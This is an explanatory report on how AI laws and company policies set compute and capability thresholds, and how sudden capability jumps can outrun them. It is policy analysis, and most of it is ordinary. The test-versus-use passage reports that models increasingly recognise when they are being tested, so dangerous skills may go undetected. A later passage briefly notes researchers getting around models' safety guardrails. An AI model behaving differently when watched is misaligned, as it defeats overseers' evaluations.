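# Setting regulatory thresholds for AI when capabilities arrive in sudden jumps

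## What is a capability threshold, and how can a sudden jump defeat it?

An AI threshold is a rule that places duties on a developer once some measured property of its AI model reaches a set level. The property may be the amount of computation used to build the model, or the model's score on a test of a dangerous skill. The developer may then have to notify a regulator, run further safety tests, guard the model against theft, or hold back its release. Some of these rules are law, and others are promises that AI companies have made in their own safety policies. The companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, while regulators have used computation as a proxy for capability.

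Any such rule has a measured quantity, a level of that quantity called the trigger, and duties that start there. The danger point is the higher level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible, and the safety margin is the distance between the trigger and the estimated danger point. A town with a five-metre levee may order an evacuation when the river gauge reads four metres, so that residents have time to leave while the water rises the last metre. This works because the town knows the height of its levee and because the water has to pass four metres before it reaches five. With AI, regulators can't safely assume either that they know where the danger point is or that capability will pass through the levels below it on the way there.

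*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives two reasons for setting the level in advance. Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks, may take significant resources and lead time to address, so the work has to start before release. Safety decisions also tend to become ad hoc when no level has been written down beforehand. But setting a level requires knowing where it belongs, and often nobody does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy that sets aside a group of potentially serious capabilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". The company promised to keep assessing them and to settle the levels in a later version.

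### What the rules measure

A model is a very large array of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, most of which today are floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 processor, which performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need to run a thousand A100s at full speed for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level in the European Union's AI Act. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the level in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, would take ten thousand A100s running for a year.

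Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and an outsider such as the firm renting out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. But nobody can infer a model's skills from the total, and the same amount of compute produces more capability as algorithms improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements, so that models from different years can be compared on one scale. Heim and Koessler rate it a better proxy for risk than the raw count but much harder to measure.

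A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems marked right or wrong. A dangerous-capability test has the same form but measures one worrying skill, such as breaking into a protected network. Developers can run it only on a model that is at least partly trained. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone with better prompts, better tools or further training may get more out of the same model. The difference between what the test showed and what the model can do with such help is the elicitation gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

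### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure and what purpose they suit.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI version might forbid any release that adds more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an event killing a thousand people (the figures are invented). Risk thresholds directly address what the public cares about, and regulators can use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Koessler and her co-authors use the term strictly. They do not count the risk categories in the EU's AI Act, because the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity. But AI risks are hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI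 lacks aviation's decades of accident data and well-understood failure modes.

A capability threshold is something a model can do that would pose an unacceptable risk if the developer took no precautions. The Forum's example is a model that gives clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Koessler and her co-authors think capability thresholds can also help decide whether a risk is acceptable and serve as a key trigger for additional safety measures. They are the most common type of threshold in company policies, largely as a compromise, because testing capabilities is easier than estimating risk and tracks danger better than measuring computation does. They leave out context, such as who will use the model and how well prepared the potential victims are. Some developers try to include that context by starting with an intolerable outcome, identifying scenarios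 that lead to it, and testing whether the model would make one of them possible.

A compute threshold applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and all three authors want to use it only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. A threshold can be low enough to catch harmless models or high enough to miss dangerous ones. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results determine which protections it needs. They would allow some precautions to begin at the compute threshold, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

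Of the three measures, compute serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Each is more relevant than the one before it but harder to measure. Capability or risk can jump even while its proxy grows steadily.

### From 4 percent to 61

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of its model every six months and tests each one for skill at breaking into company networks. Experts consider a score of 50 percent dangerous. The developer has set its trigger at 20 percent, and the protections take six months to build. The table shows two invented histories with the same starting score and the same final score.

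| Month | Gradual history | History with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 10% | 3% |
| 12 | 22% | 2% |
| 18 | 38% | 4% |
| 24 | 61% | 61% |

In the gradual history, the score passes the trigger at month 12 and the danger point at month 24. The protections are ready at month 18, six months before they are needed. In the history with a jump, the score passes both levels in the same test. Work on the protections starts at month 24 and ends at month 30, so for six months there is a model well beyond the danger point with no protections in place.

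If a score climbs by *r* points a month and protections take *L* months, the safety margin has to be at least *r* × *L* points. In the last year of the gradual history, the score rises by 3.25 points a month, so six months of work requires a margin of about 20 points, and the developer has 30. Between the last two tests of the other history, the score rises by an average of 9.5 points a month, so the margin would have to be 57 points, but the scale has only 50 points below the danger point.

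Lowering the trigger does not help much. A 5 percent trigger would still not have been reached until month 24, because no earlier model scored above 4 percent. A 3 percent trigger would have been reached at month 6, a year and a half before the jump, but without good reason. If the test has 100 tasks, scores of 2 and 3 percent differ by a single task, and chance alone moves scores this low by one or two points. The next model would have scored 2 percent again, and the developer could have fairly argued that the result was a false alarm.

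The rule still helps in this situation. A developer that tests before release learns about the 61 percent in time to keep the model in-house for six months. That protects the public against misuse of a released model, but the delay is expensive and competitors may not face it. Keeping the model in-house does nothing about dangers that begin as soon as the model exists. If the missing protection is security against theft, the model is vulnerable from the first day, even if it is never released.

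### Three things that can jump

People who say that a capability "jumped" may mean the measurement, the ability, or the harm that becomes possible. Any one of these can jump without the other two.

A sudden jump in a score can come from the way the capability is measured. Suppose each task in the break-in test has ten steps, the examiners give credit only for completing all ten, and the model's chance of success is the same and independent at each step. A model that gets 72 percent of single steps right completes the full sequence about 4 percent of the time (0.72^10 ≈ 0.04). At 95 percent per step, it does so about 60 percent of the time. So a rise of about a third in the underlying skill produces a roughly fifteenfold rise in the score. A score can also jump because the testers finally gave the model proper tools, which closed an existing elicitation gap. Or they may have tested too rarely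 and missed a steady climb between two readings.

When the ability itself jumps, the new model can do something its predecessor could not, and giving partial credit on tests, using better tools or testing more often would have revealed little progress beforehand. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models perform near chance level and the ability appears in larger ones without showing in the earlier trend. They dispute whether such abilities exist or are products of how the tests are scored.

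Harm can increase suddenly without a sudden jump in ability. If an attack requires ten kinds of expertise, someone who can get help with only nine can't carry it out. A model that supplies the tenth may be only slightly better than the one before it, yet it makes the attack possible. Ability can also jump without increasing harm, if defenders have already patched the systems it would have exploited.

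A threshold rule is meant to prevent harm, but only a measurement triggers it, so the remedy depends on whether the jump is in the measurement, the ability or the harm. Finer scoring and more frequent tests can smooth out a jump in the measurement, but they cannot give warning of a true leap in ability. Even a steady, well-measured score offers little reassurance when the harm depends on a single element that is still missing.

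### The same problem in the climate

*Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science* (Stocker, Belcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a tipping point as a critical threshold at which small changes can set off abrupt and often irreversible shifts through self-reinforcing feedback. Such thresholds are dangerous to pass and hard to locate. The parts of the climate system that have one, called tipping elements, may include the Greenland ice sheet, the Atlantic overturning circulation and the Amazon rainforest. Scientists at a Paris workshop in November 2025 recommended calling a change abrupt when the response accelerates disproportionately to whatever is driving it, which can take days or centuries (World Meteorological Organization, 2026). That definition also suits AI, where a jump is a disproportionately large gain in capability from an ordinary increase in compute. For a threshold rule, how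 quickly the jump happens also matters, because protections take months to build.

People have to set such limits under deep uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses this term when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of a system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) explains that in these conditions, the usual method of predicting first and then acting on the prediction tempts advisers to sound surer than they are. The alternative is to look for policies that hold up across many plausible futures and revise them as evidence comes in. Participants at the Paris workshop also cautioned that an unknown likelihood is not the same as a low one, a distinction blurred by the IPCC's older label, "low-likelihood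 high-impact".

Irreversibility is defined relative to a timescale. The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014) quotes the IPCC's definition, under which a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change did. Most of the warming from carbon dioxide qualifies, because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long. Publishing a model's parameters is an even clearer case, because copies spread within hours and no process can bring them back.

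Regulators in both fields face a quantity that people can measure and partly control, and that causes serious damage past some point, but there is no agreement on where that point lies. Stocker and colleagues report no consensus on the warming levels or dates at which tipping might occur. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) fear that by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's capabilities, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They conclude, contrary to the habit of waiting for data, that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, much as closing borders does little once an epidemic has spread. Bengio and colleagues describe the other side of what they call the evidence dilemma, which is that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Climate and environmental policy has had longer to devise answers,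 including planetary boundaries, which are numerical limits on human pressure set short of the estimated danger.

The comparison with climate is imperfect. A test score that goes from 4 to 61 percent is not a tipping point, because nothing in the example reinforces itself. A developer can also stop training in an afternoon, whereas nobody can stop the warming already under way. But climate scientists can study earlier abrupt changes in Greenland ice cores and seabed sediments, while an AI regulator has only a few years of test scores.

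## Which thresholds do AI laws and bills use today?

As of December 2026, the laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which developers they cover, and they leave most of the judgement about dangerous capabilities to those developers. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, also uses 10^26. Congress has passed neither that bill nor any competing bill, so at the federal level American developers are subject to a White House process whose rules are not public. No law in force sets a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

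### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) if they carry what it calls systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The Act gives no score, but Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

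Under Article 52, a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before the model exists. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

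The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, results on capability tests, autonomy and number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. For sudden jumps, the power to designate matters more than the compute threshold because it covers models that turn out far more capable than regulators would expect from their training compute, although someone has to discover the capability before the Commission can act on it.

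Providers in the group must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, should also keep a safety margin. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches. It may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the fine can reach 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

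The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure without a new law. Under Article 51, it must amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, left the figure unchanged.

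### The 2023 US order and the state laws

President Biden introduced the 10^26 figure to American rules in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Developers training a model above that level had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests. For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, such as genomes, the order set the level at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Commerce could revise both figures on its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

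California kept the higher figure in SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must state which thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, but the company chooses those thresholds itself.

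New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it uses the same compute threshold (10^26 operations) and revenue threshold as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the California and New York laws as closely related.

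The California and New York laws both define a catastrophe as harm from a single incident, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. FPF also compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, and finds that the states generally require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, before an event counts as a reportable incident. An alarming laboratory test result is therefore not usually reportable as an incident. Neither law lets officials halt a model in an emergency.

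Either state would have to pass a new statute to change the figure. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and advise the legislature.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed of the federal proposals, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, again counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill covers a company as soon as the company starts such a training run. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

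The company's duties then depend on its finances over the previous 36 months. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and, usually every three months, send the government a summary of the risks from using its models internally. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department that judges whether the company's precautions are adequate.

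When capabilities jump, a company's finances are a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up that raised $300 million would stay in the bottom tier even if it trained a model with startling capabilities. The Great American AI Act would have gone further by entirely excluding companies with revenue of $50 million or less, according to FPF.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. This definition quantifies severity but not probability, so it is not a risk threshold in the strict sense that Koessler and her co-authors use. The verifier's standard also requires judgement. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model may carry more risk than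 a less useful one.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it. The official would have to review the figure at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule is published. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the figure, because more harmless models will cross it, but better algorithms can be a reason to lower it. If developers learn to get the same ability from a third of the compute, a model that now needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations will need 4 × 10^25 and fall outside the Act unless Congress changes it.

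| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold (operations) | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, with power to designate models below it | The Commission, up or down | Three to six months for objections, less if Parliament and Council both waive them |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Commerce Department | No fixed period |
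| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | State legislature | As fast as it can pass a statute |
| New York RAISE Act | Due in force 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | State legislature | As fast as it can pass a statute |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill in committee | 10^26 | Under Secretary of Commerce, up only | At least 180 days after the final rule |

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could issue a provisional 45-day order based on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the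 order. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

An order takes effect as soon as the government serves it on the developer. By default, it also covers any model made by modifying the one it names, so a company can't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. But the power applies only to frontier models as the bill defines them, so the Secretary, unlike the European Commission, could not designate a dangerous model that used fewer than 10^26 operations.

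### The newer bills

Targeted News Service reported that Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, announced what became the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced a third proposal, the MONITOR Act.

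*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from July, when the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk.

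The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent verification organisations for testing. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release. SAFE would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require bounds on how fast capabilities grow.

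Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but see its timetable as its biggest problem. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. The hypothetical developer that produces a new generation every six months would produce three generations in that time.

The July version of FRONTIER has a similar but less obvious delay. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and no company would have to retain one until a year after the first licence was granted. If the department took all 180 days and granted a licence the next day, the wait would still be about 18 months.

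Another bill, proposed in July by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

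### What the White House does now

Federal policy has changed quickly without a statute. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. Until then, Trump administration officials had dismissed most concerns about AI and national security.

On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary process for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The same month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around the safety guardrails on both. Mills calls this the first direct use of US export controls on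 a model's parameters.

By October the voluntary process had become something close to a licence. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration has not published its framework, and that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or even who has access to it. If the framework contains a trigger, the public doesn't know what it measures or at what level it is set. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect writes this approach into law. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

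### The week after a jump

Suppose the developer in the invented example is a very large company whose recent models all took more than 10^26 operations, and its newest one scores 61 percent on the break-in test, well past the danger point. The company passed every compute threshold in the table long ago, which helps because its general duties already apply. But the new score does not by itself move the company into a stricter legal category anywhere.

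In California, the company could spend the week deciding what to do. It would have to follow its own framework. The state could seek a penalty if the company ignored a promise in that framework to halt at 20 percent, but would have little to enforce if the framework were vague. The company would owe a transparency report only when it released the model, and it would not have to report an incident yet because nobody has suffered the kind of harm that requires one.

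The European Commission has more power but would probably not use it within seven days. The company must assess and reduce the new risk, and the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and ask for restrictions. But the Commission must first learn of the score. A company whose model had only just met the Act's condition would have two weeks to notify the Commission, so it could comply and still do so after the seven days had passed.

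The response could be faster under the July FRONTIER Act if its verifiers were already at work. A verifier must report at least every six months, and must also file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of "emergent model capabilities". If it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A conclusion on Monday afternoon would reach the Secretary by Thursday afternoon, and a provisional order could stop work on the model that evening.

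Without a finding of imminent risk, the same bill allows much more time. The company has seven days after the verifier's extra report to say what it will do, and the verifier then has another seven to give an opinion. The company's response need not reach the Under Secretary until 21 days after the report, which can be four weeks after the verifier reached its conclusion.

The outcome depends largely on whether a high score on an unreleased model amounts to an imminent risk. The company would say that the model is secured in its laboratory and threatens nobody. The Secretary could answer that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, and that thieves may already be trying to steal this one. Even if the Secretary won, the first two orders would together last at most 135 days, and the missing protections take six months to build,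 so the government would need at least one renewal.

MONITOR would keep the model off the market that week unless the company already had approval. Under SAFE, officials would probably learn of the jump earliest, because evaluators would work inside the company and test the model before internal use. Neither protection would be in place on the day the president signed the bill, although SAFE's halting orders would be available almost immediately.

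If training the model took only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would fall outside the California and New York laws and the July FRONTIER Act, including the Act's emergency power, but it would still be above the EU's figure. At 5 × 10^24 operations, it would be below the EU's figure too, and the extra duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

The White House may be quickest in either case, since its export letter to Anthropic did not depend on a compute threshold. But export controls cover transfers abroad and to foreign nationals, and would not stop an American company from running the model at home or selling access to American customers. For anything export controls don't cover, the administration would have to rely on its unpublished framework, so a developer that saw its 61 percent on Monday could not find out from any public document whether it needed permission to continue.

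## Do AI capabilities arrive in sudden jumps?

The developer whose score went from 4 to 61 percent is hypothetical. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether real models improve that suddenly, and the models they first disagreed about were tiny by today's standards.

### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier experiments to collect dozens of cases of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. In these cases, test scores stay at the level of random guessing as training compute increases, then rise well above that level past a certain scale.

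On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is one five-hundredth of the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Experts can also misread a lack of improvement as models grow. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design or the way they had trained it was the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than chance.

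Wei and colleagues thought these scales could change, since better training data could produce an ability with less compute. They also acknowledged that a test that accepts only the exact answer can hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, small models gave steadily more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks.

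### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps come mainly from how tests are scored. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, and loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. The probability *p* of getting one token right therefore rises smoothly too. But if an answer has *L* tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are correct, the chance of credit is roughly *p*^*L*, which stays near zero for much of the rise in *p* and then increases steeply.

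"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the apparent jump in GPT-3 models' arithmetic ability came from how their answers were scored. It rescored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct each one, instead of by exact match, and the jump became steady improvement. It then returned to exact-match scoring with many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect such rare successes.

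"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" counted published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. At most five of the collection's 39 scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had marked by hand appeared under two rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

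BIG-Bench often applies several scoring rules to the same task, so the count is stronger evidence than it would be if nearly every task used only those two. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns, the jumps disappeared. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

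Stanford HAI, the AI institute at Schaeffer's university, reported that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. But Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because Schaeffer's work does not explain which scores will suddenly improve, or when.

Both sides can be right, because they want to predict different things. Schaeffer and colleagues said that the same models look predictable with a continuous score, but, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they never said that researchers should stop using all-or-nothing scores. A continuous score helps a regulator only if it also tracks the danger.

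### Ten correct steps

The break-in test has ten steps and gives no partial credit, so it works the way Schaeffer and colleagues describe. The table shows how a model's chance of passing depends on its accuracy at each step, assuming the steps are independent.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 2% |
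| 0.80 | 11% | 90% |
| 0.90 | 35% | more than 99% |
| 0.95 | 60% | more than 99% |
| 0.99 | 90% | more than 99% |

A model that gets half the steps right would still score exactly zero on a test of 100 such tasks about nine times in ten.

As tasks get longer, more of the rise in success rate comes from the last few points of accuracy on each step. For a task of 100 steps, the success rate is 0.6 percent at a per-step accuracy of 0.95, 37 percent at 0.99 and 90 percent at 0.999. Someone who tested only single steps would see a model that was already nearly perfect, with little room to improve.

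The steps in a real task are not independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't either. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table. A model that misunderstands the network at the start may fail at every later step.

The main reply to the mirage argument is that many harms are also all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to steal data gets none. For a harm like this, a score that rewards only complete success reflects what the public cares about better than one that gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues explain where the jump in such a score comes from, and a forecaster could use the smooth progress on each step to anticipate it, but the danger can still rise suddenly.

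How suddenly the danger rises also depends on the attacker. Someone who can try 20 times without getting caught will probably succeed once accuracy reaches 0.80, when the ordinary test score is only 11 percent. The danger still jumps, but earlier than the score does. A skilled attacker who can do the hardest steps without help benefits from a model that is reliable at the rest. The danger from such an attacker grows more gradually and starts before a novice could do anything.

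### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for abrupt changes that would remain under better scoring. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's loss in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, with its results on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

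On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, two sets of examination questions and two sets of mathematics word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. This threshold was about the same for all four, even though the tests differed in language, subject and form of answer.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two examination sets with continuous measures, and the change at a loss of 2.2 remained. Their treatment of the Brier score, for which lower is better, is the most direct answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. The score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). The models had become less confident in their wrong answers without learning to answer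 the questions, so a smooth Brier curve can look like progress on a task that a model still cannot do.

A fixed loss level also explains why an ability seems to appear at a certain model size. With the amount of training data held constant, the usual formula for loss is L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability begins when the loss falls below a level η, it begins at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). As models grow towards that size, the loss falls smoothly but the test score stays flat.

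Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. This is less alarming than a sudden jump, because a developer that tests often could catch the start of the climb. However, the developer would have had no warning from the same test beforehand.

A regulator also could not write a loss of 2.2 into a rule. Loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, so different companies' losses are not directly comparable. The largest training run in the study used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Du and colleagues say there is no guarantee that larger models will show further changes of this kind.

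### Transitions inside small models

Some researchers have looked for sudden changes during training itself. One well-known example is grokking, in which a network goes from guessing to answering new examples perfectly, sometimes long after it has fitted its training data. Du and colleagues think their results may be related. A large model could already have learned one pattern, such as adding numbers, while still learning most of its training text.

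*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It accepts the warning about misleading scores and uses continuous measurements of the model's internal workings instead, but still reports discontinuous behaviour. This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of scoring, though it may not apply to frontier models, which are much larger.

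*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a logical reason why some abilities must begin abruptly. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and the paper describes a retrieval task that no transformer can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, however the task is scored. But the task is artificial, and a model that writes out its intermediate work may be able to do in several passes what it cannot do in one.

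Whether a model learns a skill can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. It also reports that results from different seeds can form two peaks, because some models learn the skill while others of the same size don't.

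Suppose one in ten training runs produces a model with a certain skill at one model size, and six in ten do at the next size up. The average score rises moderately, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once will get just one of these outcomes, and small test runs may give it little basis for predicting which.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI capabilities arrive in sudden jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scale, but also presents the argument that they only seem sudden because of how they are scored. The survey raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under one score and grows smoothly under another. For a regulatory threshold, the choice of which score triggers the rule matters more than whether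 the ability is called emergent.

### Jumps without a larger training run

The early studies mostly examined the effect of making models bigger. Since then, much of the improvement has come from other sources, including post-training (further training after the model has learned to predict text) and inference compute (the computation a finished model uses while it works on an answer). Reasoning models combine the two. Developers train them, largely by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem at length before answering.

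Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares progress before and after reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

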